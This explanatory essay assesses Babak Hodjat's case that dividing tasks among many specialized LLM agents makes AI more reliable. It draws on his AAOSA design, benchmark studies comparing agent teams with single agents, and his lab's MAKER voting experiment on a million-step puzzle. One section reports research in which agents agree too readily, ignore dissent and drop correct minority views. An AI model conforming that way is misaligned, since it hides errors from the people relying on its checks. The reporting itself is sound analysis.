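# Babak Hodjat's argument that dividing work among many AI agents makes AI more reliable

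## Who Babak Hodjat is and what he claims

Babak Hodjat is a computer scientist who leads AI research at Cognizant, an IT services and consulting company. He argues that a business gets more dependable results from AI by dividing a job among many narrow agents than by giving the whole job to one large model. He has made this argument in op-eds, podcasts and trade interviews since at least 2024. Cognizant builds such systems for paying clients, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

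### From Dejima to Cognizant

Hodjat has worked with software agents since the 1990s, when the word meant something much simpler. In April 1997 he arrived at Kyushu University in Japan to work with Makoto Amamiya, a specialist in distributed AI. That year, according to Kyushu University's *Developer of the Natural Language Interface behind Apple's Siri* (2024), he began publishing on a design called Adaptive Agent Oriented Software Architecture. Each agent represented a single function, such as a radio's volume control or a television's channels. The agents checked each command for a part they could handle and claimed it. The system could then build its response from those claims without understanding a whole language.

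Hodjat got the idea of using agents for language when a friend misunderstood what he meant by "agent." In Dropbox's podcast interview *Babak Hodjat on building smarter, more helpful AI*, he recalled the friend's story about a woman in a Japanese bar who struggled with a remote control, gave up and told her son, "Get me the tennis." The friend assumed that an agent was a program that would obey that kind of request. Hodjat had meant something else and thought the problem very hard, but he took it on, and the work led to his first startup, Dejima.

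Dejima contributed to CALO, a project of the US defense research agency DARPA to build an office assistant. The company Siri came out of CALO. Hodjat calls himself the main inventor of the natural language technology behind Siri. He also told Dropbox that he was "not officially part of Siri", but that former Dejima staff took the technique with them when they went to work there.

He then led mobile engineering at iAnywhere, a unit of the database company Sybase, according to Cognizant's biography, and later co-founded Sentient Technologies. Sentient worked on evolutionary computation, which generates many candidate solutions, keeps the best and recombines them. Hodjat's team used the method to trade stocks. He joined Cognizant when it bought Sentient's intellectual property in 2019, and he now runs its AI lab in San Francisco.

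### The terms, and one example

Today's agents run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write code and follow instructions. An agent is an LLM with a role and a set of tools, such as web search or code execution, that it can decide to use. Hodjat usually explains the difference between a model and an agent with an example from programming. A model given a coding task writes code and stops, while an agent can also run the code, look at the result and fix what failed.

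The terms "context" and "hallucination" also matter for his argument. A model's context is all the text it has before it when it answers, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the descriptions of its tools. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that the model presents as fact.

His favorite example, reported in *AI chatbots need some healthy disagreement to work best together* (Confino, 2024), is an employee whose spouse has died. The employee has to find out what happens to their benefits and paycheck, and perhaps where they stand legally. In a single-agent system, which Hodjat calls monolithic, one model handles all of this with every policy and tool in its context. In a multi-agent system, the employee writes to one agent, which consults separate agents for benefits, payroll and legal advice and merges their answers. Each specialist agent has only its own instructions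 and tools. Because the agents have jobs like those of human staff, this kind of multi-agent system can be called a role-based network.

### Three claims in one

Hodjat's case for the second arrangement combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One of Hodjat's claims is that dividing work among agents makes them hallucinate less. In CXOTalk's *Inside the Advanced AI Lab*, a 2024 interview, he said that narrowing an agent's scope and stating clearly what it should do reduces hallucination. He also said that nobody can guarantee an LLM will never hallucinate, and advised listeners to be skeptical of any vendor who promises this.

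He also holds that people can audit a multi-agent system more easily, because the agents can log their reasoning as they pass work to each other. A monolithic model, he says, is usually used in a way that returns only a finished answer. Each agent still contains a neural network that nobody can fully read, and he does not claim that the agents themselves become transparent.

Hodjat's remaining claim is that building the network gives a company control over it. The company decides which tools each agent has, which actions need a person's approval and where employees fit into the workflow. It can also test or replace one agent without rebuilding the others. Hodjat's years at Sybase seem to have shown him why this matters. He told CXOTalk that the company's databases stayed standard on Wall Street for 15 to 20 years, well after they had stopped being state of the art, because customers found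 them so hard to remove.

Only the claim about hallucination is directly about accuracy. To settle it, someone would have to run the same task with and without dividing it among agents and count the errors. In his 2024 interviews and articles, Hodjat supported the claim with reasons and practical experience but did not report such a comparison.

### How the argument developed

Hodjat had already made most of the argument by June 2024, in a two-part interview with the business newsletter Tech Brew. In the first part, *Siri pioneer says AI push could help Apple's digital assistant catch up* (2024), he explained why he had come "full circle" to agents. AI was weak in the 1990s, he said, so developers shrank the world each program had to handle. An LLM has the opposite problem, because it can take on so many personas and do so many things that somebody has to tell it to do one job and nothing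 else.

In the second part, Tech Brew's *Cognizant's CTO of AI on how his lab is crafting generative AI*, he blamed hallucination on people who ask one huge model to answer from whatever it learned in training, without telling it where to look, how to look or how to list what it found. This diagnosis is plausible, but it does not by itself favor many agents over one, because a single agent with a search tool and clear instructions could also address the problem. The narrower claim he made to CXOTalk the same year, that a smaller scope itself reduces hallucination, is the one that calls for several agents.

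In late 2024 Hodjat wrote a two-part guide for the technology site VentureBeat, which moved from why to build networks of agents to how to build them. *Getting started with AI agents (part 1)* (2024) gives a sample instruction for an agent that passes work to others. In it, Hodjat advised companies to start from their workflows rather than the organization chart, since the same employees deal with different colleagues depending on the process.

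The sequel, VentureBeat's *Getting started with AI agents (part 2)*, contains his clearest account of why a single agent fails. He called the problem "overloading", meaning that the LLMs of the time could not consistently follow long, detailed instructions in full. His remedy, "granularization", was to break an overloaded agent into several connected ones. He acknowledged that agents can talk to each other without ever finishing, that the systems run slower than ordinary software, and that the LLM inside each agent has to clear "a relatively high bar" of capability.

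In January 2025, Hodjat presented the argument to a policy audience in *How to ensure the safety of modern AI agents and multi-agent systems*, an article for the World Economic Forum. He compared agents to a software team. He reasoned that no manager asks one engineer to write a complete customer management system, and that a team of agents for project management, front-end work, back-end work and quality assurance is more likely to finish the job than one agent. The analogy is weak in one respect, since human teams divide work partly because one person has limited hours and training, and an LLM does not share those limits. Hodjat based his argument on limits of context and reasoning, which he described as the state of the art at the time. The article's other main point, which does not depend on the state of the art, is that humans must approve the riskier actions because only humans bear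 responsibility.

He took a sharper tone later in 2025, when he agreed with his interviewer in HFS Research's *Meet Babak, one of agentic's original inventors* that the all-purpose "god model" was a trap for enterprises. He thought it was useful for laboratories such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind to pursue one, but said a business would wait ten years for something that might never be stable. He also asked who would be accountable if such a model made a bad decision in finance or healthcare.

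The largest change came after his lab built MAKER, a system that divides a long task into single steps and checks each one by voting. In TahawulTech's *Multi-Agent AI lay foundation for AGI-ready enterprises, says Cognizant CAIO*, Hodjat said that LLMs can make catastrophic mistakes after only a couple of hundred reasoning steps. He offered MAKER's error-free run of a million steps as the reason to use many smaller agents. He also said there that a multi-agent system on Cognizant's own intranet had cut incident tickets by 45% across 11 million inquiries. He gave no figure for a single agent doing the same work, so the result is better evidence for putting agents on an intranet than for using many of them.

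By early 2026 he had added an argument about energy. In *Cognizant CAIO Babak Hodjat explains how Agentic AI will transform enterprises*, Singh quoted him on a million-agent system that ran without errors on a small model. Hodjat said a larger model would have needed fewer agents but had a much larger energy impact.

Hodjat's conclusion stayed the same over these two years, but the kind of agent he recommended changed. In 2024, each agent roughly corresponded to a department, such as payroll, benefits or legal. In the later interviews, his main evidence came from agents that each perform one tiny step. This change explains his apparent reversal on small models, which he had warned in VentureBeat might need a lot of prompt engineering or fine-tuning. A payroll agent has to interpret a vague request, choose tools and communicate with other agents. An agent that performs one small step does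 none of this, so a weaker model may be enough. For the same reason, success with tiny steps is not yet evidence that a network of department-level agents will make fewer mistakes.

### The design he argues against

Hodjat described his opponents' position most fully in *Single Agent vs Multi-Agent*, a post Cognizant published on February 11, 2025. His examples of "a single agent to rule them all" were two OpenAI products: Operator, which carried out tasks in a web browser, and Deep Research, which searched the web and wrote reports.

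He then made the case for that design himself. On this view, AI systems are already smarter than people in many ways, and reasoning models do very well on benchmarks that most people would struggle to pass. A human engineer who lays out a network of agents is therefore arranging the work of systems more intelligent than the engineer. It might be better to give one very powerful LLM access to all of a system's software interfaces and let it decide how and when to use them. People would still be in charge because they would state the goal.

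He contrasted this with two weaknesses of LLMs: they have trouble knowing what they do not know, and current training methods deal badly with the unexpected effects of creative actions. He argued that a network lets engineers build in checks, redundancy, fixed rules and human fallbacks. But every agent in a network is an LLM with the same two weaknesses, and a company can also put fixed rules and human approval around a single agent. The weaknesses are therefore a good reason to add safeguards but a weaker one to divide the work.

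Other points in the post do depend on having several agents. Instructions, dialog history, memory and tool descriptions take up context, and each agent in a network carries less of them. A company can collect data on one agent's behavior and fine-tune only that agent, or run that agent on the company's own premises when the data is sensitive. Regulators could require an independent third party's agent for risky operations.

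Hodjat also drew on his own coding experience. When OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got stuck repeating itself, he would switch to the non-reasoning GPT-4o, which often got past the problem. He concluded that no single LLM suits every agent. This is one user's experience with two models from 2024, and it supports mixing models more than building a network of agents with job roles.

### Bias and business interest

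Hodjat admitted at the end of the post that he had always leaned toward multi-agent designs. He suspected that, because of his bias for modularity, "I'm not quite seeing the other side of this argument clearly". His career reflects that preference, since he was building systems out of small agents more than two decades before LLMs gave him a new reason to do so.

His employer, Cognizant, also has a commercial stake in multi-agent AI. It offers a multi-agent toolkit under its Neuro AI brand, and in October 2026 it launched AI Nexus, which it describes as a "modular, multi-model operating layer" for enterprises (Cognizant, 2026). That same month, as Gandharv (2026) reported in *Cognizant Q3 Earnings*, chief executive Ravi Kumar listed "agentifying" clients' core operations as one of four priorities that together represent a multibillion-dollar opportunity. Cognizant also sponsored the Fortune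 conference where Hodjat spoke in October 2024 and received coverage under the sponsorship agreement, as Confino disclosed.

But Cognizant could profit even if Hodjat is wrong about single agents. EconoTimes' *Cognizant Organizes OpenAI Delivery Group of More Than 25,000 Professionals* (2026) reports that the company has built a large practice around the products of OpenAI, whose design he criticized. EconoTimes' *Cognizant Forms Claude Frontier Capability Group of More Than 25,000* (2026) describes a similar group for Anthropic's Claude models. In both cases, Cognizant sells the work of fitting AI to a client's business. Hodjat argued for that work in Rediff's *AI Enablement Requires Engineering* (2025), where he said that a company cannot just "sprinkle" itself with AI assistants "and be done with it".

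## How a network of specialized agents is meant to reduce errors

Hodjat prefers to connect agents using an updated version of Adaptive Agent Oriented Software Architecture (AAOSA), which he developed in the 1990s. In the original, each agent followed hand-coded rules. In the current version, each agent is an LLM that has a written job description and calls the agents below it in the network as tools.

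### The bereavement request, step by step

In the bereavement example, the employee types "my significant other passed away" into the search box on the company intranet. In the network Hodjat described to VentureBeat, the message goes to a top agent, which can call an HR agent and a legal agent. Those two can call agents for benefits, payroll and legal advice.

The top agent first asks the agents below it whether all or part of the message is their responsibility, instead of trying to answer it. The HR and legal agents ask the agents below them the same question, and the agents pass their claims back up.

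The top agent then asks each agent that claimed part of the request what information it needs. The benefits agent needs to know which plans the employee has and whether the deceased was a dependent. The payroll agent needs the company's bereavement leave policy and current payroll setup. An agent that receives such a list checks whether other agents can supply the details and sends any unanswered questions up the chain, so that the top agent can ask the employee. Once it has the details, the top agent delegates the parts of the request, collects the answers and merges them into one reply.

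Each call between agents includes the text of the inquiry and a "mode", which specifies whether the receiving agent should claim its part, list its requirements or respond. If the network calls each of the five lower agents once in each mode, one message from the employee leads to 15 calls.

The step in which agents list their requirements probably addresses hallucination most directly. An LLM that lacks a fact may invent one, but this step instructs it to list what it needs instead. The claiming step is less safe, because every claim is an LLM's judgment and can be wrong. For example, if the employee's work visa depended on the spouse and the company had no immigration agent, the merged answer might leave out the visa.

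Hodjat writes in Cognizant's *AAOSA* (2026) that he proved the approach sound and correct in his PhD. But the proof covered rule-based agents parsing formal grammars, so it does not guarantee the same for LLMs, which can misread a request.

### Why he forbids loops

Hodjat requires the network to be a directed acyclic graph, which means that its links run one way and following them never leads back to the same agent. Without this rule, a payroll agent might ask the benefits agent whether the spouse's coverage had ended, and the benefits agent might ask payroll whether the deductions had stopped. They would then wait for each other or pass the question back and forth. Hodjat calls this a "tailspin" and says that the rule greatly reduces the risk.

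In 1998, Hodjat, Savoie and Amamiya, in *An Adaptive Agent Oriented Software Architecture*, let agents send requests back to agents that had already handled them, and suggested that special agents could watch for endless loops. The current design rules out circular links, so the payroll and benefits agents cannot consult each other directly. Anything one needs from the other has to go through an agent above both, which may shorten it or leave something out.

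The 1998 paper also recommended keeping each agent simple, because a simple agent had fewer patterns to recognize and could learn more easily from feedback. The claim that narrow agents hallucinate less came later, with LLMs.

### Where the extra accuracy is supposed to come from

Hodjat's first reason is that each agent carries a shorter context. In his 2025 post for Cognizant, he wrote that LLMs struggle to stay faithful to everything in a long context, even when they can accept one that long. This is a reasonable concern, but an agent with less context also has less information about the rest of the job.

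In his 2026 article, Hodjat also advised that an LLM's general knowledge should take "a back seat" whenever an agent has its own documents or tools, because that knowledge goes out of date and the LLM is more likely to make things up when relying on it. The payroll agent should therefore read the number of leave days in the company's policy rather than recall a typical number from training. A single agent can look things up too, so the network's only advantage here is that each agent has fewer documents to choose from.

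The third reason, tuning a separate model for each job, is the least tested in the comparisons below.

The last method is redundancy, in which a second agent repeats or checks the first agent's work. Its value depends on how many errors the second agent catches, and on the two agents not making the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of checking

If five agents work in sequence, each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95^5, or about 77%. A checker after each agent can raise this figure, but the gain depends heavily on the checker. These numbers are hypothetical.

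| Checking after each agent | Success rate per step | All five steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 77% |
| Repairs 20% of errors | 96% | 82% |
| Repairs 80% of errors | 99% | 95% |
| Repairs 20% of errors but spoils 1% of correct answers | 95.05% | 78% |

The last row matters because a checker can also change a right answer to a wrong one. Correct answers are far more common than errors here, so a weak checker loses most of its benefit if it spoils even a small share of them.

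The bereavement agents can work side by side, but their success rates still multiply if the employee needs every part of the answer to be right. The same is true for a single agent that has to get all those parts right. Dividing the work therefore helps only if the narrow agents are more accurate or better checked, and if that gain is larger than the losses from passing messages. If narrowing the jobs raised each agent's accuracy from 95% to 97%, all five would succeed 86% of the time, up from 77%. But if each of the four handoffs between them also worked only 97% of the time, the figure would fall to 76%.

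### Teams and single agents on the same budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether teams of agents outperform single agents in practice. They tried 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and computing budget. In one kind of team the agents worked without communicating, in another they debated as equals, in a third they reported to a coordinating agent, and a fourth combined coordination with debate. AAOSA most resembles the third kind, since each of its agents coordinates the agents below it.

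The table gives average success rates from Kim and colleagues.

| Task | Single agent | Coordinated team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (coordinated) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (debating) |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% (debating) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (combined) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (not communicating) |
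| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (combined) |

The teams did 0.3% worse than the single agents on average across all tasks and kinds of team, but they did far better in finance and far worse in planning. Kim and colleagues examined the records of individual runs to find out why. In finance, one agent could study regulation and news while a second read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent working through the same sources in turn did not study any of them in enough depth. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. A coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were redundant, and the messages about them used up the budget.

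Hodjat's bereavement example looks more like the finance task. Benefits, payroll and legal advice are mostly separate questions that different agents can research at the same time. This makes the example favorable to his design, but in many business processes each step depends on the one before. The office tasks are the closest match to the work Hodjat has in mind, and on those the coordinated team did slightly worse than the single agent.

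Kim and colleagues found that teams whose agents checked each other's work made on average 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer in finance. Teams whose agents did not communicate made 4.6% more. This is probably the best evidence for Hodjat's claim about hallucination, though it supports checking more than division of labor. Coordinated teams still did not finish more tasks than single agents, succeeding 46.3% of the time across all six sets, compared with 46.6%.

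They also estimated that teams stopped helping once a single agent could do about 45% of a task set. Statistical support for this threshold is mixed. The effect weakened when they accounted for having only six task sets, but the rule held in 15 of 16 cases that paired a model with either a software repair or a command-line task set. If the rule holds more widely, better models will shrink the range of tasks worth dividing. The strongest models in the experiment, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

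Hodjat could fairly object that this was not quite a test of his design. The agents ran on general models with different role prompts, so none had the job-specific tuning he recommends. The teams had at most nine members, and none was a deep hierarchy like AAOSA. But when Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in coordinated teams, the strong models helped more as specialists than as coordinators, which should worry anyone who plans to save money with weak specialists.

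Hodjat expects companies to need hundreds or even thousands of agents, far more than such experiments cover. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and estimated that a fixed budget leaves too little for each agent when there are more than three or four. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the most efficient size for a web development team at about eight agents, judged by tokens (the chunks of text that models process) per agent. AAOSA may avoid part of this problem, since each agent talks only to its immediate neighbors. But a deeper hierarchy means more handoffs, and neither study measured how much those reduce accuracy.

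### Anthropic's result and its price

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the best-known success for multi-agent systems, a product in which several Claude agents investigate a question together. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 sent out subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, this team beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests, where another LLM graded the answers.

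The team also used far more computing power. Constellation Research, citing Anthropic's account, reports that agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude* adds that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from reading and thinking more, which a single agent could also do up to the limit of its context. A company that cares more about the quality of the answer than its cost might still choose the team, but the result does not show that dividing a fixed amount of work makes it more accurate.

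Teams of agents have done less well in comparisons that hold more things equal. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites work from the same year by Xu and colleagues, who gave single agents the same tools and retrieved documents as teams. The single agents often did as well or better, at much lower cost. Anthropic itself became more cautious. Its *Building multi-agent systems* recommends starting with one agent and describes elaborate teams that lost context at every handoff and spent more tokens on coordination than on the work.

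### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied these breakdowns in 1,642 records of runs from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. The frameworks failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time. The researchers traced 44.2% of the failures to the design of the system, such as vague roles, 32.3% to poor coordination between agents, and 23.5% to poor checking of the result. The results show that splitting a task creates new ways to get it wrong, though the failure rates alone do not show that a single agent would have done better.

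AAOSA is designed to prevent some of these failures. Agents in the study sometimes withheld information or failed to ask for clarification, and Hodjat's design requires agents to ask. The best defense of his argument is that engineers can fix bad designs, which Cemri and colleagues also tested. *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems* reports that better prompts raised the score of one framework, AG2, from 84.3% to 89% on math problems. Better roles and structure raised another, ChatDev, from 89.6% to 91.5% on programming problems. The largest gain Cemri and colleagues got from such changes was 15.6%. These improvements are worthwhile but not enough for frameworks that fail on half of their tasks.

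### Cognition's objection

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued against teams of agents in a 2025 post titled "Don't Build Multi-Agents". *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025) summarizes the post's two principles: agents should share their full record of work, not just individual messages, and every action involves implicit decisions that can conflict with another agent's.

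*Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), jxnl.co's account of a session with Cognition co-founder Walden Yan, compares such systems to a game of telephone, in which information disappears as people pass it along. The standard example of the problem is a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird. Floyd's *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* explains that two agents building separate parts of the game could not see each other's work, so the parts did not match. Giving both agents the full task did not solve the problem, since each still made choices that the other could not see.

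This objection contradicts Hodjat's first reason for expecting fewer errors, which is that each agent would see less information. Cognition thinks agents make mistakes because they have not seen enough. Either can be right, depending on whether the parts of the job affect each other.

LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, replied that "reading" tasks are easier to divide than "writing" tasks, according to Plushcap's summary, *How and when to build multi-agent systems*. Several agents can search different sources without interfering with each other, but several agents editing one program can easily break each other's work. eChai Ventures' *AI agents · How Founders Use AI* (2026) reports that Cognition now accepts extra agents for research or review, as long as only one agent writes.

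By that standard, the bereavement network is fairly safe while its specialists look up policies and the top agent writes the reply. The risk increases when the specialists start to act. For example, the benefits agent might remove the spouse from a health plan while the payroll agent keeps deducting the old premium. A well-written summary from the top agent will not fix that conflict.

### The comparison with microservices

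Another objection is that most companies may not need teams of agents, even if such teams can work. OODA Loop's *Multi-agent AI is the new microservices* excerpts an opinion column that compares these teams to microservices, an earlier fashion in software in which small, separate programs together do the job of one large application. The columnist grants that microservices had real advantages but says many companies broke up applications that worked and then had to build layers of tools and teams to manage the pieces. The columnist thinks companies are about to repeat this mistake with agents.

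Hodjat's best answer is that different departments in a large company already own different applications, each with its own search box, and software vendors are adding their own agents. Unless someone connects these, employees will have to work out which one to ask and repeat their question to each. This is a good reason for a large company to build a network, though it concerns convenience and ownership, not accuracy. A small company with one set of policies could probably do without one.

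In one respect, the comparison with microservices makes agents look more reliable than they are. Microservices normally exchange data in fixed formats that engineers can test exactly. Hodjat prefers agents to communicate in natural language, because their messages can then still work when the underlying software changes. But that flexibility also means an agent can misunderstand a message without producing an error that an engineer would notice.

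Cognition, the microservices columnist and the research teams all address multi-agent systems in general and do not answer Hodjat by name.

### Agents that agree too easily

Hodjat has raised a serious problem with his own approach. At a Fortune conference in October 2024, he complained that agents are "too agreeable" to debate well, as Confino reported. He wanted agents to challenge each other and produce something better, but found that they agreed on an answer almost at once. He blamed the fine-tuning that developers use to keep models from behaving badly.

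Later research suggests he was right to worry. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed discussions between agents on subjects that included medicine, coding and finance. Many failures appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers, when they agreed too early, ignored dissent or dropped a correct minority view. Isolated mistakes in the first round were not the main problem. Because the study covered only failures, it does not show how often discussion does harm. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, however, debating teams did slightly better overall than single agents.

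AAOSA depends less on debate than many designs because its agents mostly claim separate parts of a request. But agents' tendency to agree with each other still weakens the redundancy that Hodjat relies on. A checker that sees another agent's answer and tends to approve it is closer to the 20% row of the table than to the 80% row. Having agents answer separately before their answers are compared would remove the pressure to conform, but agents that share an underlying model may still make the same mistake.

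## The million-step experiment and what it shows

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes the million-step run of MAKER, the voting system from Hodjat's lab. Hodjat is one of the paper's nine authors, and the run is the best experimental evidence for his argument.

### The puzzle behind the experiment

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. Researchers can therefore make the task much longer by adding disks, without making any single move much harder.

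In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Accuracy on Hanoi fell to almost zero at about eight disks, or 255 moves. It collapsed at about the same point even when the prompt included the solution method. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble following logical steps as well as finding them.

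Other researchers thought the models understood the puzzle but made mistakes while carrying out the moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several leading models could write a short program that solved the puzzle with 15 disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that the collapse is consistent with small random errors accumulating.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of slip directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total, so no planning was needed. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Removing the history reduced this effect, which supports MAKER's practice of starting each step afresh.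 Reasoning models did not show this effect.

MAKER also grew out of an earlier paper from the lab. In *Position*, Meyerson and Qiu (2025) argued that developers should calculate how much more work a system must do as the job grows, instead of copying the roles of a human team. In one of their examples, a quality assurance agent and a debugging agent reread a whole program and its history for every bug. Agents that look at one function at a time do far less work. But the example assumes that every function has a complete and correct specification, which is rare in real software.

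### How MAKER works

Each model call in MAKER makes one move. Its prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. The model returns its move and the new position. A program passes these to the next call, which receives nothing else from earlier calls.

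MAKER asks the model the same question several times and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, if the first three answers match, MAKER accepts that move. If one of them differs, it keeps asking until one answer leads by three, for example by four votes to one.

Before counting a vote, MAKER discards any answer that is too long or has the wrong format and prompts the model again. Meyerson and colleagues call this "red-flagging". They had noticed that such answers were often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Their format check also rejects any position in which the 20 disks do not each appear exactly once. Ordinary code can catch these wrong answers before the vote because the puzzle has a fixed set of pieces.

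Meyerson and colleagues refer to each model call as a microagent. All the microagents used the same model and had no tools, and their prompts differed only in the position and the previous move. One could equally describe MAKER as one model that a program calls millions of times, clearing its context each time.

### The arithmetic of voting

Let p be the per-step success rate, the probability that one call gets one step right. In the worst case, all wrong answers are identical, so the right answer has a single rival. The chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is then p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). If all the calls are independent and every step has the same p, the chance of getting all s steps right is:

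(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

For the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives these results:

| Per-step success rate (p) | Lead required (k) | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 (no voting) | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 3 | 99.9% |
| 99% | 3 | 34% |
| 99% | 4 | 99% |
| 90% | 8 | 98% |

At p = 99% and k = 3, voting picks a wrong move about once in 970,000 steps, or roughly once in the whole puzzle. Raising k to 4 makes wrong moves 99 times rarer.

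This is also why the cost grows slowly. A task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger to be equally safe, so the required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. The total number of calls is roughly s times k, so the cost grows as s ln s.

Meyerson and colleagues also calculated what happens if each call makes several moves. Votes have to match exactly, and long sequences of moves rarely do. At p = 99%, by their formula, making 1,000 moves per call would cost more than 10,000 times as much as making one. But making ten would cost only about 9% more than making one, so the calculation supports avoiding long calls much more strongly than it supports limiting each call to one move.

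Voting depends on the right answer being more common than any wrong one. If p is 40% on one step and the wrong answers agree, voting with k = 3 gets that step right only 23% of the time, compared with 40% for asking once. Requiring a larger lead lowers that figure further. Suppose the employee who wrote "my significant other passed away" was not married, but the model assumes a marriage in 60% of its calls. Voting with k = 3 would then produce the wrong assumption 77% of the time.

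### The run

Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on random samples of moves to estimate p and the cost of a full run. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors per step but would have cost more overall. For a 95% chance of success, gpt-4.1-mini needed k = 3. They limited each answer to 750 tokens.

MAKER then solved the 20-disk puzzle with no errors. It needed at least three calls for each move, or more than three million in all. The number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round of voting, as the theory predicted. One successful run fits the estimate but does not establish how often MAKER would succeed.

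Splitting the task would not have been enough without voting. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a chain of single calls has only a 50% chance of getting through about 700 moves. Splitting mattered because it made each answer short enough that separate calls could give the same one.

### Errors that repeat

The formula assumes that errors are independent. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. But this sample covered only about 1% of the puzzle, so it could easily have missed a few unusually hard moves.

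In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on some moves. Meyerson and colleagues counted these moves, and would have expected one or two at most if errors were independent. The count was much higher when they allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens and used a program to repair bad formatting. Discarding long and misformatted answers removed some of these correlated errors but made little difference to the average error rate, because long answers were rare. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

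Move 10,241 took 18 rounds. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some calls read one list from the wrong end. They mistook disk 14, at the bottom of the peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. These answers passed the format check because all 20 disks were present. The right answer eventually won, but Meyerson and colleagues acknowledged that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can ruin a long task.

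### Where voting failed

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that this happens in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps a block of red checkers with an equal block of blue ones along a single row. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the strategy and compared three methods: one move per call, one move per call with MAKER's voting rule at k = 3, and their own system, LEAD.

| Checkers of each color | Moves | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
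|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting helped at first but failed completely at 195 moves, a tiny fraction of the length of the Hanoi run. Most moves were easy, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. On those moves, more votes only confirmed the mistake. Each call received only the current position, so no later call could detect an earlier mistake.

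Pushkin and Abbé left out MAKER's step of discarding suspect answers, so this was not quite a test of MAKER. On the hardest moves, o4-mini mostly left out one checker from a long row of identical ones, which made the board too short. A check like the one MAKER used for its 20 disks would have rejected those boards, so the full system might have done better. Such a check works only when someone knows in advance what a valid answer looks like.

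LEAD handles hard moves, those on which the votes disagree, by having the model plan eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then voting on the move those plans contain. At 13 checkers, this used nearly five times as many tokens as plain voting. Its success suggests that the smallest possible step is not always the most reliable, which is similar to Cognition's argument that agents fail when they have too little context.

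### Would different models make different mistakes?

One possible remedy is to have several models vote. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with largely different moves in Checkers Jumping, so combining their votes might help there.

The evidence from ordinary questions is less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. On one large set of results, every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance. This happened more with models from the same developer and with more accurate models, so using better models may not solve the problem of shared errors.

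*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Repeated calls to one model can fail in the same way. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), researchers ran a single web research agent 40 times on each of 830 questions. It averaged 54.1%, but it got 21.2% of the questions right every time and 13.5% wrong every time. An average success rate above 50% is therefore not enough for voting to work, because the model may still be wrong nearly every time on many questions. A benefits or legal inquiry is more like these web research questions than like a Hanoi move.

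### From a puzzle to a business

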